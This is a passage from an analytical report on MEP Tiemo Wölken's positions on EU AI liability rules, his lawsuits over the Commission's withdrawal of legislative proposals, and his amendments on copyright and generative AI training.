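Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and blamed industry lobbying. He pointed out that the AI Act is supposed to prevent harm, while liability rules apply once it has happened. In *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025), Sergey Lagodinsky, the German Green who had also tabled amendments to the AI Act, gave examples of what the existing laws do not cover. AI might damage tools that people use for work, or a company might deploy a sound AI system badly. Someone might also use a flawless AI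 model to write an app at home that harms a stranger. Lagodinsky argued that companies would invest less if they could not tell which national rules a judge would apply to them.

Frattone was less sure about the benefit for companies. They would still have needed lawyers in each country, because the proposal barely changed the substance of national law. She concluded that its withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses. She also saw liability as a reason for companies to obey the AI Act, since courts could use a breach of the Act as evidence of fault. That seems to be the best argument for the directive, because a victim already knows that something has gone wrong, while an authority has to discover a breach before it can impose a fine.

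Wölken's position on these details is unclear. His reported statements on the directive are about how the Commission withdrew it, not what liability rules should contain. Wölken may well share Gebhardt's 2020 demands, which were those of his group, but nothing he said in public establishes that he wanted strict liability or a reversed burden of proof.

### Wölken v Commission

Wölken announced his legal action on 22 July 2025, after several requests for documents, according to Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of ‘AILD’ Directive*. He complained that the Commission had not been transparent about withdrawing the AI Liability Directive and a regulation on standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a company must use to follow a standard such as 5G or Wi-Fi. The regulation would have created an EU register of these patents and random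 checks on whether they were essential, as Linklaters' *EU SEP Regulation battle escalates* explained. Carmakers and phone makers hoped it would make licences cheaper and more predictable, while patent owners such as Nokia opposed it.

He had been the S&D's shadow rapporteur on the patents regulation, on which Parliament had adopted its position in February 2024. *SEP Regulation court clash will test EU Commission's right to withdraw bills* (Preiss, 2025) reports that he called the claim that no agreement was foreseeable a "flimsy excuse" and "clearly fabricated". His criticism is stronger here than it would be for the AI Liability Directive, on which Parliament had no position. Still, the Council had not agreed on the patents regulation either. The governments that opposed its withdrawal fell far short of the majority needed to pass it, according to ip fray's *IP Europe, Nokia welcome definitive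 withdrawal of EU SEP Regulation* (2025).

In his statement, Wölken noted that the withdrawals came after Commission President Ursula von der Leyen met US Vice President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris, according to MLex's *EU lawmaker sues European Commission over AI liability, patents bills withdrawal* (2025). Kroet reported that he described his requests as "primarily an opportunity for the Commission to clear up such rumours" and accused the Commission of delaying them instead.

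The timing is weak evidence of American pressure. Vance criticised European regulation in Paris on 11 February, the day the Commission adopted its work programme. The Commission prepares the programme well in advance, so a speech or meeting at the summit is unlikely to have put the directive on the list of proposals to withdraw, though the American government could have made its wishes known earlier. Frattone accepted that American opposition might have played a part, but thought the directive's prospects had been poor before the summit. Earlier drafts of the list would help to settle the matter, which is a good reason to want the documents.

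He made his requests under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives every EU citizen and resident a right of access to documents of the EU institutions. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend this once by another 15. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and the same time limits apply. If it refuses again or does not answer in time, the applicant can sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. The court can annul the refusal, but the Commission then decides on the request again and may find another reason to withhold some documents.

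Wölken brought three of the 18 new access cases filed against the European Commission in the General Court in 2025, according to the *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026). The report gives only the names and numbers of his cases, which are T-483/25, T-662/25 and T-784/25. Judging by its place in the sequence, T-483/25 is probably the action he announced in July, but the report does not show which of the two withdrawals it concerns.

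T-662/25, which he filed on 26 September, is about the patents regulation. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal for regulation on standard essential patents* summarises his arguments. He says that the Commission wrongly relied on an exception for ongoing decisions, although it had already withdrawn the proposal, and that it failed to identify and keep all the relevant documents. The summary also says that he wants the court to annul the withdrawal, but this does not fit a case about access to documents and probably confuses his suit with Parliament's.

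The argument about ongoing decisions depends on dates. The Commission decided to withdraw the patents proposal on 16 July. An applicant has two months and ten days to sue, so if Wölken sued on time, he received the refusal no earlier than 16 July. That favours him, though the Commission could answer that the withdrawal was not complete until it was published in October. On missing documents, a May 2025 judgment helps him. The General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to release text messages between von der Leyen and the head of Pfizer because the Commission had not credibly explained why it did not have them (*Stevi and The New York Times*, T-36/23).

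The General Court decided none of Wölken's three cases in 2025. That is not unusual, since all its judgments on access to Commission documents that year were in cases from 2023 or 2024.

### Parliament's own lawsuit

Parliament has also sued the Commission, but only over the patents regulation and in the higher court, the Court of Justice. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, filed the case (C-727/25) on 14 November 2025 to meet the deadline. The plenary approved this on 25 November by 334 votes to 294, with 11 abstentions, according to ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision to withdraw SEP* (2026). Unlike Wölken, Parliament wants the court to annul the withdrawal. It argues that the Commission ended the legislative procedure without legitimate grounds and failed to cooperate sincerely with the other institutions, according to the Official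 Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 14 November 2025* (2026). If Parliament wins, the proposal will return to the stage it had reached before the withdrawal.

The case will not be easy to win, because the Court of Justice held in 2015 that the Commission may withdraw a proposal if it supports its reasons with "cogent evidence" or arguments (*Council v Commission*, C-409/13). The Commission had withdrawn that proposal because it feared that amendments would defeat its purpose. It justifies withdrawing the AI Liability Directive with a prediction that the legislators would not agree, which gives Parliament more to challenge. A judgment is unlikely before 2027.

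Parliament could have brought a similar case over the AI Liability Directive, but on 3 December 2025 JURI recommended against it by 20 votes to two, with one abstention (European Parliament, *Minutes*, 2025). *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the centre-right firmly opposed suing and that progressive members gave up the idea to avoid harming the patents case. Wölken attended that day as a substitute. The minutes do not record how each member voted on the recommendation, but other members cast the S&D's votes in every roll call of the same session, so he probably did not vote on this either. The time limit for challenging the withdrawal has since expired, and only a new proposal from the Commission could revive the plan.

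## What does he want for copyright and generative AI?

Wölken holds that companies may train AI on copyrighted works unless the rightsholder has opted out, and that collective licences should get creators paid. He and other Social Democrats set out this position in September 2025, in amendments to a report by Axel Voss. Voss thought the EU's existing copyright exceptions did not cover such training at all.

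### The 2020 report

Wölken first worked on the subject as the S&D's shadow rapporteur for Parliament's report on intellectual property and AI, whose rapporteur was the French liberal Stéphane Séjourné. Parliament adopted the resolution by 612 votes to 66, on the same day as its resolutions on AI ethics and liability. In the S&D's press release on liability and intellectual property, Wölken called for human creators to be protected and said that data should be "shared and accessible, not owned".

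The resolution distinguished between works that people make with the help of AI and works that AI generates by itself. A composer who uses software to clean up a recording is still the author, and ordinary copyright law applies. If someone merely presses a button and a program produces the tune, no human has made the creative choices that copyright protects. Parliament thought such works might not qualify for protection.

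Wölken's slogan about data works well for temperature readings from a factory but is harder to apply to a novel, which has an owner even when a computer treats it as data. Two years later ChatGPT made this a practical problem, because its developer had trained it on an enormous amount of other people's writing.

### What the law allows

Developers have to copy texts to train a language model, and copying a protected work normally requires permission. The 2019 copyright directive, which also contains Article 17 on uploads, makes two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to generate information.

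Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rightsholders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved this use. For material on the open web, the reservation should be machine-readable. A newspaper might, for example, put an instruction in its site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may not visit. Neither article requires payment for copying.

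Lawyers disagree about whether this covers the training of generative AI. The definition of mining is broad enough to include it, and the AI Act requires developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if the article did not apply to training. Others argue that legislators in 2019 were thinking of software that finds patterns in data, and that chatbots can compete with the authors whose books they were trained on. Under the "three-step test" in international and EU law, an exception must be limited to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and not unreasonably harm the rightsholder. Critics say mass training for commercial chatbots fails this test.

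The courts have not settled the matter. In September 2024 a Hamburg court held that the research exception allowed a non-profit organisation to copy a photograph for a dataset used in AI training. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the text and data mining exception did not cover the memorisation of song lyrics in OpenAI's models. A Hungarian publisher's case against Google (*Like Company*, C-250/25) directly concerns Article 4. It was still pending before the Court of Justice when the Commission answered Parliament's March 2026 resolution on AI and copyright.

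The AI Act does not change copyright law, but Article 53 supports it by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, the official template for the summary requires the names of the crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10 per cent of the web domains that the provider scraped. Small companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A novelist can therefore learn that a provider scraped a certain website, but not whether it copied her novel.

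### Voss's report

Voss presented his plan in June 2025 in the European Parliament's *Draft report on Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), an own-initiative report that could only urge the Commission to act. JURI members tabled 370 amendments, which the committee published that September in the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025). Wölken is the first signatory of more than sixty of these amendments. The names are not in alphabetical order, so he probably led his group's work, as a shadow rapporteur would.

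Krzysztof Śmiszek, René Repasi, Lara Wolters and Victor Negrescu co-signed nearly all of Wölken's amendments. Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the AI Act, co-signed most. The committee combined many of the proposals into the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which it sent to the plenary. The table compares the three texts on the main points. The EUIPO is the EU Intellectual Property Office, which registers EU trade marks and designs.

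| Question | Voss's draft, June 2025 | Amendments signed by Wölken, September 2025 | Committee's text, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Article 4 cover AI training? | No. The EU should widen it or create a separate exception. | Yes, but it needs clarification. | No clear answer. It asks for swift clarification and an additional legal framework. |
| Who keeps the list of opt-outs? | The EUIPO, in one central register | Central, federated or sector registers, which the EUIPO monitors | The EUIPO, which can also refer to existing lists |
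| What must developers disclose? | An itemised list of protected works | As much as is technologically feasible | An itemised list |
| What if they do not disclose it? | Courts presume that they used the work, and they cannot rebut this. | They can rebut the presumption. | They can rebut the presumption. |
| How do creators get paid? | An immediate payment obligation until the law changes | Voluntary collective licences, with outside rate-setting as a last resort | Voluntary licences, and a study of payment for past use |

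### Does the exception cover training?

Voss wrote in his draft that Article 4 "was neither drafted nor intended" to regulate AI training. Amendment 105 deleted this claim, and amendment 289 stated instead that Article 4 "encompasses the training of GenAI". Only Wölken, Śmiszek, Repasi, Wolters and Negrescu signed amendment 289. Benifei and the Spanish Social Democrats Leire Pajín and José Cepeda did not, although they had supported the deletion.

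The S&D group was divided, so Wölken's reading can't be called its position. Pajín, Cepeda and their colleague Marcos Ros Sempere tabled an amendment stating that generative AI services involve several acts that the exception does not cover and that need creators' prior consent. Negrescu signed amendment 289 but then tabled his own version of the same paragraph, which kept Voss's statement that the exception does not currently cover training.

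On this point he was closer to Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, and Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of Voss's own group. Złotowski pointed out that Parliament's press release on the 2019 directive said Article 4 would "contribute to the development of data analytics and artificial intelligence". That weakens Voss's claim about what legislators intended, though few of them can have foreseen generative AI. Technology companies rely on the same reading. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for users' rights and the public domain, has also argued that the two exceptions cover training and that the opt-out strikes a reasonable balance.

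Publishers and authors have a strong objection to this reading. If Article 4 covers training, a developer owes nothing to an author who never opted out, perhaps because she had not heard of the rule or because no suitable tool existed when the developer copied her book. Amendment 47 conceded much of this by describing current opt-outs as "often impractical" and too opaque to enforce, and the committee adopted that passage almost word for word. Wölken's case for keeping the exception therefore depends on making the opt-out work.

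He also wanted to keep Article 3 for researchers. Amendment 2 cited the freedom of the arts and sciences in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, alongside the right to property, which Voss had relied on. Amendment 4 added the right to share in scientific advancement. The committee added this right to the report's legal references and cited the Charter's article on the arts and sciences in a paragraph protecting research and education. It left out amendment 37's reference to authors' moral rights, such as the right to be named.

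### A register of opt-outs

Amendments 134 and 308 tried to attach the opt-out from AI training to the work as well as the website. A photographer may bar AI crawlers from her own website, but if a travel blog without such a bar copies one of her pictures, a crawler can collect it there. Under the amendments, she would enter the picture in a register, which developers would check before training.

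Voss wanted one central register at the EUIPO. Wölken and his co-signatories also allowed for registers by sector, since the music industry, for example, already keeps its own large catalogues. The EUIPO would have monitored the system, mediated between the two sides and arbitrated disputes. The committee gave the EUIPO the task of managing the list, as Voss had proposed, but not the power to arbitrate. It also asked the Commission to assess first whether such tools were necessary and feasible.

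Rightsholders worry that registration will become compulsory in practice. Copyright arises automatically, and the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries from making its exercise depend on formalities such as registration. A photographer with 100,000 pictures may not have time to list them all. Laurence Farreng, a French liberal, and her colleagues were sceptical of a central register and insisted that it must not invalidate earlier opt-outs. The committee accepted this condition, which would make the system fairer but less useful to developers, because they could not assume they were free to use every work missing from the register.

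### Disclosure and proof

Voss's draft required developers to give an itemised list of every protected work they had used. Amendment 146 replaced the list with transparency "to the maximum extent technologically feasible", including the source of the content, when the company collected and used it, and the legal basis. This was meant to let rightsholders tell whether a developer had used their work. Amendment 326 called for the AI Office to demand more detail in its template. It allowed for trade secrets but added that companies should not use them to avoid legitimate disclosure.

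Wölken's position was somewhat unbalanced, because he wanted an itemised list of the works that creators had opted out but not of the works that developers had copied. The technology industry would say that this is realistic, because a crawler collects billions of pages and cannot identify who owns each text or picture, while a photographer knows which pictures are hers. But developers have far more money and computing power than a photographer, and they could publish the addresses from which they took material without working out who owned it. The committee restored the itemised list of copied works.

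The amendments were more successful on the burden of proof. Under Voss's draft, if a developer failed to meet its transparency duties, a court would have had to treat the work as used in training even if the developer could prove otherwise. Amendments 174 and 338 made this presumption rebuttable, as did one by the Greens' David Cormand. The committee agreed, although Voss had tabled an amendment to keep and extend his stricter version. A developer could then use complete records to show that it had never copied the novel, but would probably lose that argument without them. In both versions, a developer that lost in court would pay the rightsholder's reasonable costs.

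Proving that a work was used helps an author less on Wölken's reading of Article 4 than on Voss's, because the use may be lawful if the author had not opted out. Amendment 338 partly dealt with this by requiring the developer to show that it had complied with copyright rules and exceptions. It also applied to developers that refused to join collective licences. This conflicts with amendment 306, under which participation should be voluntary for AI providers as well as rightsholders, because a company is not entirely free to refuse if refusing reverses the burden of proof.

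In these amendments, he also supported a rebuttable presumption against AI companies, which the AI Liability Directive had also used. Two months after he announced his lawsuit, Amendment 336 called for "a clear liability regime for AI services and products". It did not specify whether liability should be strict or depend on fault, and the committee left it out.

### Who should pay, and how?

Voss called on the Commission to immediately impose a payment obligation on providers of general-purpose AI. In the explanatory statement to the final report, he suggested a flat fee of 5 to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Wölken and ten colleagues signed Amendment 250, which deleted the obligation. The amendment included no justification, but there are good reasons for the deletion. The Commission cannot create such a charge without legislation, and a flat fee would make companies pay the same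 share whether they had respected opt-outs or ignored them.

He and his colleagues preferred collective licences, in which an organisation negotiates for many rightsholders at once. Amendment 20 argued that a fairly paid creative sector is also a source of good training data, so AI companies have an interest in its survival. Under amendments 303 to 308, news publishers, musicians, book publishers, academic publishers and film producers would each have had their own agreements. A songwriter could have joined the music agreement and received a share of the fees, or used the register to refuse. Amendment 304 recommended these agreements as the default way to license works for training. If one side refused to negotiate in good faith, the Commission was to explore whether a trusted third party could set the rate.

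This would help a songwriter who could never negotiate alone with a company such as Google. But Article 4 already lets developers use works unless the rightsholders opt out, so developers would presumably buy a licence only if enough valuable works were opted out. That may be the case for recent news and popular music, but it is less likely for the work of an obscure poet, which a developer can easily do without.

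Many larger rightsholders had a different objection, that letting a third party set the rate would limit their freedom to decide whether to sell and at what price. Farreng and Cormand both defended that freedom in their amendments. The committee supported voluntary agreements by sector "where appropriate", but it dropped the default and the rate-setting, and said that rightsholders must remain free to set their remuneration. It turned Voss's immediate payment obligation into a request that the Commission examine payment for past uses, and rejected a global licence for a flat fee.

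### What AI produces

Voss wrote in his draft that AI-generated content should not receive copyright. Amendment 351 limited this to content that does not meet the established criteria for protection. A novelist who used AI to suggest a chapter title would keep her copyright, in line with the distinction Parliament had made in 2020. The committee's text denies protection to content "fully generated by AI" that does not meet those criteria.

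Wölken also tabled amendment 214 on deepfakes with the Social Democrats Adnan Dibrani of Sweden and Christel Schaldemose of Denmark, warning that realistic imitations threaten people's right to their own body, face and voice. The committee adopted most of the wording and asked the Commission to investigate protection against deepfakes made without consent. This is the clearest case of his wording reaching the final report.

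### The votes and the Commission's reply

JURI approved the report on 28 January 2026 by 17 votes to three, with two abstentions. Wölken voted for it, as did the four other S&D members who took part. The plenary adopted the resolution on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. He probably supported it there too, though the totals do not list individual votes.

In its reply, the European Commission welcomed the resolution but promised little. It left the meaning of Article 4 and of valid opt-outs to the Court of Justice, and said it would examine the mining exceptions in its review of the 2019 directive. It was finishing a study of an opt-out register that would recognise works by digital fingerprints, an idea close to what Wölken had proposed. It would also explore ways to make licensing easier. On the presumption of use, it mostly described the existing template for training summaries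 and said it would consider whether rightsholders needed more help getting information. It made no commitment on payment for past uses.

### Does this fit his opposition to upload filters?

Wölken's proposals for AI mostly fit the SPD's 2019 position on upload filters. The party's alternatives to filters would have paid creators without blocking uploads, and his licensing amendments apply much the same idea to AI companies. Amendment 201, on automated enforcement, said that malicious actors had abused copyright tools to restrict press freedom. It opposed automated takedowns by generative AI without effective safeguards and called for human oversight. The committee kept a general demand for safeguards but dropped the reference to human oversight.

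The opt-out register is harder to reconcile with his earlier position. To respect a list of individual works, a developer has to compare the files it collects with reference copies, much as an upload filter does. The software could mistake a review that quotes a poem for an unauthorised copy of the poem. But the consequences are much smaller, because the developer would only leave the review out of its training data, while an upload filter would stop the reviewer from publishing it.

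Filters on what a chatbot produces are closer to the old dispute, because they can stop a user from making a lawful parody. The committee wanted measures against infringing output to allow parody, quotation and criticism, in words close to an amendment by Cormand. Wölken's amendment 233 also helped, by changing Voss's complaint about AI content that "imitates" original works to one about content that infringes them. Copyright does not protect a style, so a company that had to prevent every imitation would also have to block much lawful work.
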